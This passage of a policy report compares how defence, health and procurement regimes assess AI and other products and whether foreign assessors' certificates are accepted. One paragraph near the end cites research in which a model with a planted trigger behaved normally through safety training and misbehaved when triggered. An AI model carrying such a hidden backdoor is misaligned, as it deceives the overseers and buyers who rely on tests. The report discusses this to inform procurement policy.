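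Individual assessors were also scarce. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, of whom 290 were qualified to lead a team, and every team needs a leader. If 100,000 companies needed a new certificate every three years, each leader would have to run about 115 assessments a year, or more than two a week. This estimate is rough, since the number of leaders was growing and some companies could have assessed themselves, but under any plausible correction there would still have been too few leaders in November.

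In January 2025 the Pentagon's Inspector General also reported that the department had not effectively carried out its process for authorising assessors, known as C3PAOs. Some had been authorised although their files did not show that they had met every requirement, and nobody was running a quality check that would have caught this.

GAO criticised the Pentagon for depending on private firms to supply enough assessors without documenting what it would do if they didn't. Officials said that the supply was outside the department's control, and that senior staff could waive the assessment requirement if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not produce assessors, that frequent waivers could undermine the programme, and that under the Pentagon's own memo they were not appropriate for work that only security-cleared contractors could do. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan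 for such risks.

The Pentagon created demand for assessments faster than anyone could train assessors. Nationality rules alone did not cause this shortage, since foreign firms could apply. Recognising allied schemes would have helped a little, by taking some foreign suppliers out of the queue and letting foreign assessors work without a separate American approval for each firm, but most of the queue was American. An AI scheme that began with a similar mandate would run short of assessors even sooner, because far fewer people know how to assess a model than a computer network.

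### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC, four months before it was due to begin. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote in a memo that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). Officials also said there were too few assessors for the more than 100,000 contractors, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*.

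The legal blog Byte Back (2026) reports that a second memo told contracting officers to remove the requirements for outside and DIBCAC certification from new tenders, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. But Section 170.9, which sets the rules on who may issue the certificates, was still in the federal code three days after the announcement.

The cost argument is weaker than the capacity argument. When the Pentagon redesigned CMMC in 2021, it put the price of an assessment at between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The US Small Business Administration has estimated up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The larger figure presumably includes the cost of securing a network as well as proving that it is secure. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, so the suspension saves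 an honest firm only the assessor's fee and the work of preparing for the assessment.

For now, contractors assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2, and the Pentagon carries out selected assessments of its own, according to the Department of War's CMMC page. This is close to the arrangement whose failure led Congress to demand CMMC. In August 2026, Poireault reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. A company that falsely affirms compliance can face a claim for damages under the False Claims Act, which may deter some firms from lying but does less to prevent sincere mistakes by firms that misjudge their own networks.

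The Cyber AB defended outside assessment in its reply to the Pentagon's request for comments, calling the programme's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy" while agreeing that duplicated paperwork should go. It has an interest in defending the scheme because it runs it, but it is right that self-assessment and independent assessment are different kinds of evidence.

The reform has moved more slowly than the suspension. The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) listed the offices its members came from, including acquisition, intelligence, the SBA and the White House, but no allied government. Davies promised to publish the task force's report. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the Pentagon asked contractors to explain by 14 August how to lower barriers to entry "without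 degrading the protection of federal data".

Two days before the 60 days ran out, officials were still working through more than 1,100 responses totalling over 10,000 pages. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is a modest majority, given that the request went to the firms that would have had to pay. Davies also said the programme should rely less on assessments made at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

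Because of the suspension, the Canadian parts maker can now satisfy the Pentagon by assessing itself, so it no longer faces two outside assessments. The Pentagon still does not formally recognise a Canadian certificate, but the firm could use the same evidence when it scores itself. Duplication has fallen because the Pentagon requires less proof, and it will return if the Pentagon restores outside assessment without recognising anyone else's.

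### Who tests military AI

Neither the United States nor Britain has an equivalent of the C3PAO for military AI. Their armed forces mostly assess systems themselves, using evidence from suppliers.

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It implements five ethical principles, including human responsibility, reliability and the reduction of bias. Each major part of the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that part applies the rules. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks before and during development, and refer the riskiest projects to senior officials or ministers. The ministry does not license outside certifiers to make these decisions. A supplier such as Accelleo can offer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence, but the project team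 still has to judge the system.

American rules are stricter about testing, at least for weapons. Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, requires hardware and software verification and realistic operational tests. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. After a system changes, the military must test it again to check that its safety features still work. A December 2024 manual adds instructions for operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

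Specialised military organisations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, test AI weapons, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the larger programmes. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the director's office to fewer than 50 people, about half its previous size. For commercial models such as Claude, the Pentagon has shared the testing with cloud providers.

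NATO has agreed on principles for responsible AI but has made less progress on methods for checking that systems meet them. Its 2021 AI strategy committed the allies to six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability. In February 2023 the alliance's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish by the end of that year. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO still described an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluating and validating AI as something it had yet to build. Meanwhile, each ally decides for itself whether a system meets the principles.

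Some allies have gone further in small groups. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States held a joint trial at Upavon in southern England, using AI-equipped drones and ground vehicles to find and track military targets. They exchanged models and retrained some of them in flight. The trial showed that close allies will share models and test ranges, but it was a demonstration and did not oblige any of the three to accept another's test results when buying a system.

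### The inspectors that NATO allies already share

Allies routinely accept each other's inspections of ordinary defence goods. STANAG 4107, a NATO standardisation agreement, provides for the mutual acceptance of government quality assurance, in which a government checks that a supplier is meeting the quality terms of a contract.

Suppose Norway buys radios from a factory in Italy. Norwegian officials identify the risks, such as a new soldering process, and ask the Italian authorities to monitor them. Italian government inspectors visit the factory, check those risks and report back. Norway relies on the report, so it does not have to send its own inspectors. The Italian authorities can decline some or all of the work, for example if they lack the staff, and the factory remains responsible for its products.

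In the United States, DCMA does this work. It inspects American factories on behalf of allies and can ask allied inspectors to do the same for the Pentagon. Although the agency insists on leading every joint cybersecurity assessment, its officials do not object in principle to trusting a foreign government's findings.

Shared standards make this trust easier. The main one, AQAP-2110, adds NATO requirements to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and AQAP-2210 adds rules for software. The Norwegian and Italian officials know what the contract terms mean because both governments use the same documents. Inspectors also usually answer narrow questions, such as whether the factory followed its approved process or whether a batch passed the test that the contract specifies.

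An ally could inspect AI in much the same way. If Norway were buying software that spots drones in radar data, its contract could specify the software version, the test recordings and the maximum false-alarm rate. Italian inspectors could then watch the supplier run the test, confirm that it used the specified version, and check the training data records. Norway would add its own trials in Arctic weather and against the drones it expects to face. AQAP-2210 already gives inspectors a basis for checking how a supplier develops and controls its software.

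The allies would first have to agree on what to measure, which neither NATO nor the civilian standards bodies have settled for AI. They would also need inspectors who understand models and a way to keep up with suppliers that release new versions every few months. Secrecy would exclude some systems altogether, because the test data could reveal what an army can and cannot detect. Even so, allies need not repeat the checks they could already share, such as those on version control and training records.

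STANAG 4107 covers inspections by governments, not commercial certifiers. If Accelleo sold its software to the Pentagon, an American official could ask for British government inspectors to examine the company's quality controls, and could rely on their report. The official might also consider Accelleo's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but nothing in CMMC, the American weapons-testing rules or STANAG 4107 obliges the Pentagon to accept it in place of its own assessment.

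## What do health systems require, and can one audit serve several countries?

Medical regulators have been trying to use each other's assessments for almost thirty years. A company in Munich might sell software that scores mammograms and flags the ones that may show cancer. The software would count as a medical device in the EU, Britain and the United States, but the rules on who should assess it differ in each market.

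| Market | Who assesses the software | Must the assessor be domestic? | What a foreign assessment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A notified body that the company picks and pays | It must normally be established in the EU, but foreigners can own it | It cannot replace the EU certificate, though the company can reuse its test data |
| Great Britain | Nobody, if an EU notified body has done so; otherwise a British approved body | An approved body must be established in Britain, but foreigners can own it | An EU certificate is enough, and approvals from three other countries should count from 2028 |
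| United States | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Yes, it is a federal agency | A certificate does not count, but clinical data and some laboratory tests do |

### The notified body

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs a certificate from a notified body. The notified body reviews the company's quality management and its technical file, including the clinical evidence that the software finds cancers. It then audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The certificate is valid in every member state, so a hospital in Lisbon can't insist on a Portuguese one.

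This rule is about location. BSI, whose owners have not changed, worked as a notified body from Britain before Brexit and now does the same work through a Dutch subsidiary.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives notified bodies more to check, including training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The manufacturer doesn't need a second certifier, because the notified body that handles the device rules can cover the AI rules in the same procedure once national authorities are satisfied that it knows enough about AI. The notified body can examine the training and test data. It must run its own tests if the manufacturer's don't satisfy it, and as a last resort it can ask for access to the model. This review comes much closer to providing the evidence a hospital needs than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which an auditor can finish without testing anything.

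These duties were not due to apply to medical devices before August 2027, and they may change before taking effect. EU negotiators have agreed politically to amend the AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026). The EU is also setting procedural rules for notified bodies to make their device assessments more predictable for manufacturers.

### Britain takes Europe's word

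After leaving the EU, Britain built its own version of this system. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) designates approved bodies, and a device that one of them has certified can be sold anywhere in England, Scotland and Wales, as MHRA's *Approved bodies for medical devices* (2023) explains. BSI is designated until the end of 2030, according to MHRA's *List of UK approved bodies for medical devices* (2025). The British arms of German groups such as TÜV SÜD and DEKRA are also designated. Northern Ireland still follows the EU's rules.

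Most manufacturers have never needed the British mark, because Britain went on accepting the EU's CE mark. More than 90% of the devices registered for use in Great Britain carry a CE mark. That acceptance was due to end in 2028 or 2030, depending on the device, but on 21 October 2026 the government announced that it would indefinitely accept devices that meet current EU rules. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) notes that Parliament still has to approve the change, which the MHRA wants in place before the first deadline on 30 June 2028. The Munich company will have to register its software, monitor it in use and appoint a "UK responsible person", but it won't need a British assessor.

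Of the 1,056 responses to the government's consultation, 608 supported accepting all the devices in question, 335 opposed it, and 102 wanted a narrower version. Seven of the nine patient groups that responded were opposed. They worried about safety oversight and about who would be accountable if nobody in Britain had reviewed a device. The worry is fair, since the MHRA has no authority over a notified body in Munich, though it does have authority over the product and the responsible person. According to Hogan Lovells' *UK Medical Devices Reform* (2026), the draft British device regulations closely follow the EU's, so a review by a British approved body would mostly repeat the notified body's.

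Britain is more cautious about American approvals. The draft regulations create a separate route, due to open in mid-2028, for devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia. Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The British government will let software approved this way use the new route only if the manufacturer demonstrates "entire equivalence" in biological, technical and clinical characteristics. In the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), 169 of 287 respondents supported including software and some implants on these terms. Some of the others wanted more scrutiny of software that contains AI, and several respondents thought the test too hard to pass. It does look hard for AI, because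 two models trained on different mammograms may be about equally accurate but would be hard to describe as technically the same.

The accreditor's nationality matters in one part of the same reform. Makers of low-to-medium-risk diagnostic tests will need a quality-management certificate from a certifier accredited by UKAS. The government will also accept certifiers accredited under the IAF's international arrangement, but only for countries in the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific nations that Britain has joined. Under that wording, a Canadian certificate qualifies but a German one doesn't. The same kind of peer evaluation stands behind both, so the difference presumably reflects trade policy rather than competence.

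Britain is meanwhile trying to strengthen its own assessors. The MHRA wants the domestic route to focus on technology new to the market, including AI. In September 2026 the government proposed giving the MHRA the power to license devices itself instead of relying on certifiers, partly to build domestic capacity. This would put the expertise in the regulator, where it is most useful. The government said its plans to accept foreign approvals were unchanged.

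But a domestic route isn't necessarily strict. Patient Safety Learning reported that experts had told the *Health Service Journal* the draft regulations were "a disgrace". Under the draft, software that diagnoses a condition can face more scrutiny than software that treats one. A company could certify its own AI chatbot for patients with severe mental health problems, and the chatbot would be in the same category as a walking stick.

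### The FDA does its own review

The Munich company's European certificate doesn't allow it to sell the device in the United States. The FDA's staff review the device themselves, usually through 510(k). In 2025 they cleared 3,238 devices that way, compared with 27 through the route for new kinds of device and 41 through full premarket approval (Loh, 2026, *2026 Commences*). The agency has authorised more than 1,300 AI-enabled devices (MedDeviceGuide, 2026, *MDSAP Audit Preparation Guide*).

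The evidence behind the certificate is easier to reuse abroad. The FDA accepts foreign clinical studies that meet its standards for conduct, although it will want to know whether results from Bavarian women hold for American women. It also accepts foreign laboratories' results for some kinds of safety testing, through a scheme that builds on the international recognition of accreditors. The company still has to write a new submission comparing its software with a product already on the American market, but much of this work isn't duplication because nobody in Europe asked for that comparison.

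Updates are a particular problem for AI, because a model that improves every few months could need a new assessment each time. The FDA lets a manufacturer get a plan of future changes approved in advance, and Britain has drafted a similar rule. Under the British draft, once an approved body has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without full recertification, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026). A company could write one plan for both regulators but would need two approvals. The two agencies may cooperate more closely, since they said in April 2026 that they would explore mutual recognition for devices (Reed Smith, 2026).

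### The 1998 agreement that never started

The United States has tried mutual recognition of device assessments before. In 1998 it signed an agreement with the European Community covering several kinds of product, including medical devices. European certifiers would inspect manufacturers' quality systems on the FDA's behalf and evaluate some low- and medium-risk devices, and American certifiers would do the same for Europe. FDA guidance made clear that certifiers would assess against the importing side's requirements, so a German certifier would have had to apply American rules for devices exported to the United States. Under the FDA's (1998) final rule, the importing authority "may normally endorse" the resulting reports, so it could refuse.

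The US and the EU allowed three years for building confidence in each other's certifiers. When that period ended in December 2001, neither was ready to list any, and they extended it by two years. FDA's *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a progress report written jointly with the Europeans, covers the next twelve months. The FDA confirmed in January 2002 that a British certifier, SGS Yarsley, met its criteria, and in July that a German one did. It carried out six audits jointly with European certifiers, and SGS Yarsley inspected two manufacturers on its own. In November the FDA was still asking the American certifiers for details of their staff, management and legal status.

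The device annex never became operational, partly because nobody could start until both sides had listed a substantial number of certifiers, so the two European firms that had qualified had to wait for the others. The FDA was also getting to know private foreign companies one at a time, and those companies were learning American law for what might be little work.

The annex on drug factories, which relied on government inspectorates, also stalled, but the two sides revived it in 2017. By July 2019 the FDA had recognised the drug inspectorates of every EU member state. It probably helped that the inspectors were public officials, as they were in NATO's shared quality inspections.

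### One audit, five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) has a narrower aim and has done much better. The regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run it together. It began as a working group of an international regulators' forum in 2012 and became fully operational in 2016, according to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* (2025). It works like this:

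1. The five regulators jointly approve certifiers, which the programme calls auditing organisations. They assess each one and watch it at work. Its nationality doesn't matter, and BSI and TÜV SÜD are both on the list.
2. A manufacturer hires one of these certifiers. The audit must cover every member country where the manufacturer sells, so a company can't get certified for Canada and leave out Brazil.
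3. The auditors follow a common script based on ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and add each country's own requirements as they go. They grade every failure from 1 to 5.
4. The certifier sends its report to the regulators. If it finds something serious, it has to warn them within days.
5. Each regulator decides for itself what to do with the report. Canada won't license most devices without the certificate. The FDA accepts the report in place of a routine inspection, but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem.

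The audit repeats in a lighter form in each of the next two years, and then the cycle starts again.

This is a common core with national annexes, in which every country accepts one assessment and adds only its own extra checks. Here one team does the core and all the annexes in the same visit. No regulator has to accept another's decision, which may be why the FDA agreed to this arrangement after the 1998 one failed.

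*MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) reports that the programme covered 7,357 facilities by June 2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier. Only Canada requires participation for access to its market, though Brazil may require it of foreign manufacturers. It is hard to say how many companies would have joined without Canada's requirement. Canada's rule works against fragmentation, since a company that has to pay for the audit anyway can use it in four other countries.

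Other countries can join in part. Affiliate members use the audit reports under their own rules and tell the five regulators each year how they have used them, but they have no vote (Bouchra, 2026). South Africa and Malaysia became affiliates in 2025. Official observers can make suggestions, but the five regulators make the decisions. Britain and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership, according to *Call to manufacturers* (2026), a report by the trade association MedTech Europe on the programme's June meeting in Kyoto. The EU is not a member either. Several regulators are exploring audits that combine the programme with their own rules, and MedTech Europe was looking for manufacturers willing to let European officials observe such audits. If that works, one team could audit the Munich company for six jurisdictions in a single visit.

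The programme covers how a company is run, so its report can't replace a product review. McCarty (2025), in *Little interest shown in premarket use of MDSAP audits*, found that regulators had mainly signed up to use the audits after a device is on the market. An auditor in Munich might usefully discover that the company had released a new version of its model without testing it, or that it ignored complaints from radiologists. But the auditor doesn't run the model on mammograms, so the certificate contains no figure for the share of cancers the software finds.

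### Switzerland falls out of the system

For years, Switzerland's Mutual Recognition Agreement with the EU did what the 1998 agreement was meant to do. It covers 20 product sectors, and a manufacturer needed only one assessment, in either place, to sell in both. The agreement has to be updated whenever product rules change. When the new Medical Devices Regulation took effect in May 2021, the EU declined to update the chapter on devices because Switzerland had not accepted a wider agreement on settling institutional questions. The EU had proposed a limited fix with a transition period that March, but the two sides could not agree on it, according to the trade report *EU-Switzerland* (2021).

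SQS, Switzerland's only notified body for devices, could no longer certify them for the EU market, although the dispute had nothing to do with the competence of Swiss assessors. Its existing certificates were no longer valid there, and its clients had to start again with a notified body in the EU. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) explains that every Swiss exporter took on the same obligations as a manufacturer in any other non-EU country. Exporters had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels.

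Swiss Medtech, the industry's association, put the cost of meeting these requirements at CHF 114 million initially and CHF 75 million a year after that. Its figures are more likely to be high than low because it was lobbying for a settlement. They also mostly measure the cost of being outside the market, as only the companies that had relied on SQS paid for the same assessment twice. This suggests that losing recognition can be expensive even when little testing has to be repeated.

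Switzerland did not retaliate. It kept accepting devices with EU certificates, though their makers had to appoint a Swiss representative, and in November 2022 its parliament told the government to open the market to FDA-approved devices too. But Switzerland could not fix the loss of information by itself. Its authorities are excluded from the EU's joint surveillance of devices already on the market, which makes it harder for them to react quickly to unsafe products, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

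MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the EU and Switzerland signed a package of agreements that would restore recognition. Switzerland would have to keep its product rules in line with the EU's, and an arbitration procedure would handle disputes like this one. Recognition would return only when the whole package takes effect, which requires approval from the Swiss parliament and probably from voters. More than five years after recognition lapsed, the EU still doesn't accept Swiss device certificates.

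### Does it work on this machine?

The clinical reason for repeating an assessment is stronger than the diplomatic one, because an AI model can do well on one hospital's patients and equipment and badly on another's. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial product much like the Munich company's on three years of past scans from 55,916 women in one regional British screening programme, and compared the results with the actual outcomes.

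The product recalls a woman for further tests if her score is above a threshold. With the preset threshold, it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the main test group, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service had recalled. When the researchers reset the threshold using local data, the figure fell to 13.0%. They then found that a software upgrade on the X-ray machines had roughly tripled the product's recall rate, so they needed a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, the product would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found and 47 of the 138 that had appeared between screening rounds.

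The study tested one product in one region, with no radiologist to overrule its decisions. Still, a hospital that relied on the original threshold would have called back nearly half its patients, and even an accurate certificate based on tests elsewhere would not have shown this risk.

A British certifier could have missed the problem just as easily as a German one if its scans came from another region or from before the upgrade. The problem depended on the equipment and its software version, which vary between hospitals in the same country and change from year to year. A national retest is therefore a poor substitute for a local one.

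Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reached a compatible conclusion in September 2026. It recommended introducing new models in stages, under close supervision at first, and monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in service (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). In its earlier call for evidence, 73% of respondents did not think the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The MHRA has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations (InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*). In the MHRA announcement, Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test was whether the NHS had the skills, systems and capacity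 to introduce and monitor AI safely on the scale required. Accepting a foreign certificate is safe only if someone at the hospital keeps monitoring the product.

### Private checks on American hospitals

American hospitals use many AI tools that the FDA never reviews, such as those that schedule staff or draft notes. No federal rule requires hospitals to have these tools independently checked, but several private organisations now offer such checks. Some call their approval "accreditation", although it is closer to certification because they assess hospitals and companies rather than certifiers.

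URAC, which has accredited healthcare organisations for 35 years, launched an AI programme in September 2025 with one track for developers and another for users. About ten organisations had signed up by the end of the year, and more than 20 states had asked about it. The programme covers areas such as contracts, data and transparency. URAC's president, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare (2025) that it assesses "the quality of the program, not the commas or the coding in the tool". Its limitation, like that of ISO/IEC 42001, is that it does not evaluate the AI tool itself.

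The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an industry body, published a standard for predictive health AI in the same month. It deals more directly with the product, with requirements for verifying data, recalibrating a model and testing it on deployment, but it leaves out generative AI. Developers declare their own compliance and the association doesn't check, so it doesn't know how many use the standard.

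The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, could reach many more of them. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of hospitals and technology companies, issued guidance on governance, privacy, monitoring, bias and staff training, and announced that a voluntary certification would follow.

CHAI had once planned a more ambitious project, a national network of assurance laboratories that would test AI products on patient data from many hospitals. The case for the laboratories was strong, because few small hospitals can do what de Vries and colleagues did, and a laboratory could test a product once for hundreds of buyers. But CHAI's members included Microsoft, Google and large academic hospitals that develop AI themselves, and Republican members of Congress complained in 2024 that such companies would be judging their smaller competitors. Officials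 in the Trump administration also criticised the coalition, and by the end of 2025 the laboratory plan had been abandoned.

The critics had a point about conflicts of interest, but there are ways to address these without abandoning the laboratories, such as barring each one from testing products made by its owners or their rivals. The market that has replaced the plan isn't obviously better for small companies. A start-up may now need to satisfy URAC, declare compliance with the CTA's standard and answer each hospital's own questionnaire. Requirements are therefore fragmented even within one country, and a hospital may still not know what threshold to set on its own machines.

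## Do procurement rules and AI laws shut out foreign assessors?

A government can restrict where an AI system comes from, who may assess it, or both. Outside defence and health, a government can be strict about only one. American purchasing rules restrict foreign AI but don't mention foreign assessors, while the EU admits AI from anywhere but restricts who may certify it.

| Rules | Is foreign AI allowed? | Who assesses it? | Can the assessor be foreign? |
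|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchases through the General Services Administration | Limits on foreign-controlled models | The government, using the contractor's documents and its own tests | No outside certifier is required |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the same terms as European AI | The provider in most high-risk cases, otherwise a notified body | A notified body needs a legal base in the EU, unless its country has an agreement with the EU |
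| China's rules for public generative AI | Only if it passes the Chinese procedure | The provider or a firm it hires, then the regulator | The regulator makes the final decision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, though large foreign firms need a local representative | A certifier, if the provider wants one | The main existing scheme is Korean |

### The American clause

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, published a draft contract clause for AI suppliers, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let contractors use only "American AI Systems", meaning those developed and produced in the United States, and banned any AI component that a non-American entity made, developed or controlled.

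Almost no modern AI product could have met that condition. CGP (2026), a trade association of government contractors, pointed out that even US-based companies use cloud infrastructure around the world, foreign training data, overseas developers and open-source components written by international communities.

The March draft also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with any framework other than the federal government's. A vendor that had adjusted its model to satisfy a European notified body would have had to tell the contracting officer. GSA attached no penalty to this, but it treated foreign assurance work as a possible problem with the product, though a buyer might equally have seen it as evidence in the vendor's favour.

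GSA dropped the ban in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), contractors would instead have had to "maximize" their use of large language models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate, free of foreign control. They could still have used incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, if these introduced no security risk. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) sets out the criteria, which also covered foreign governments that could compel a developer and control by an adversary government.

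The June draft addressed a more specific worry than the March draft. GSA asked for comments on whether the clause dealt with the risk that a foreign owner could covertly change a model, and so affect government decisions, while the contractor stayed the same. The Pentagon had a similar worry about Anthropic, an American company, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to this risk.

The final text took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation" from GSA's regulations. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains that contracting officers may use such language immediately and must use it from the effective date until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts used by agencies across the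 government. GSA has yet to carry out the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments.

The final GSA clause still includes requirements on a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Contractors must pass these requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data, with exceptions for some open models. A contractor must make its best efforts to vet those subcontractors. It shows compliance through their attestations and its own records, and the clause does not require an independent check of the model's origin.

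### Open models get different treatment

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final clause defines three kinds of openness:

- Fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. Contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to these.
- Open-source components, such as a free software library. These get the same exception.
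- Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data. These get no exception.

Drawing the line here makes sense because a developer's nationality matters less if it publishes everything. Outsiders can then search the training data for planted material or trace a strange behaviour to its source. With only the weights, they can test the model but can't see how it came to behave as it does. The exception is still a little generous, because a training set may run to trillions of words, and publishing it doesn't mean anyone has read it.

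DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, among the most popular Chinese models, fall outside the exception because they are open-weight. So do most of the open models that American and European companies release. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had raised the possible exclusion of open-source AI over the summer. BSA, a software trade group, had asked GSA to remove the foreign-based limits on open-source components. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA partly agreed. Subcontractors now have duties under the clause only if they handle government data, but authorship still counts for open-weight models.

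### The government as assessor

The clause does not require vendors to use a certifier, so it does not shut out foreign ones. A vendor could include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a British or American certifier in the documents it hands over, but the agency would not have to give it any weight.

GSA has instead reserved the right to run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. In the March draft, the vendor had to supply the testing tools, while the government owned the benchmarks and did not have to disclose them. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes unannounced assessments with the government's own benchmarks in the June version too. Under the final clause, the government can suspend use of a model at any time,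 whereas the drafts provided for suspension until the vendor fixed the problem.

This has advantages. A vendor can't train its model to pass a test it hasn't seen, and officials get practice in judging AI. But no one else can use secret results. A Canadian ministry buying the same model would have to do its own testing, even if the American tests had covered most of what it needed to know. It could ask the US government for the findings, but the clause doesn't provide for sharing them.

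The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is also too unclear to certify against. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know exactly what it meant and feared that officials could use it to reject content they disliked. Certifiers test against published requirements, and no certifier, foreign or domestic, could certify compliance with this one. GSA removed most of the earlier language about "unbiased AI principles", which pleased several critics, but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to those principles if asked.

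### When testing may not settle the matter

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models in American business (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months on it, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

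The chairs compared this with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment through American phone networks. Congress's intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that removing Chinese models later would take years. The chairs want to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

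They report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, no certificate can establish that such a model is safe, whoever issues it, and a buyer has to judge the model by who made it.

The concern has some basis. In 2024, Anthropic researchers planted a trigger in their own model and showed that it could behave normally through safety training, then misbehave when the trigger appeared. But hidden behaviour is a reason to distrust tests of any model whose training the buyer can't inspect, including the leading American ones, so the case against Chinese models has to rest on who might have planted something and why. The chairs offer evidence about motive, such as state funding and Beijing's aim of international influence, but part of their case is in a classified annex that outsiders can't assess.

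Testing also works for some questions, such as how capable a model is, which an evaluator can answer without knowing the maker's loyalties. According to the chairs, NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber operations.

A ban on Chinese models would also create work for assessors. The chairs point out that anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. So a ministry that wants to exclude Chinese AI needs someone to check which models are in the products it buys. GSA relies on attestations from subcontractors, who may not know where their models came from. A certifier that checked provenance would be more reliable, and a Japanese or Dutch certifier could do this without making the result less reliable.

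A ban of this kind could lead to fragmentation if governments came to rely on origin instead of asking for evidence, but it is not fragmentation in itself.

### Which systems need a European notified body

The EU's AI Act does not restrict AI by country of origin. A provider in Texas or Shenzhen can sell a high-risk system in the EU if it meets the same requirements as a French provider and appoints a representative there. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

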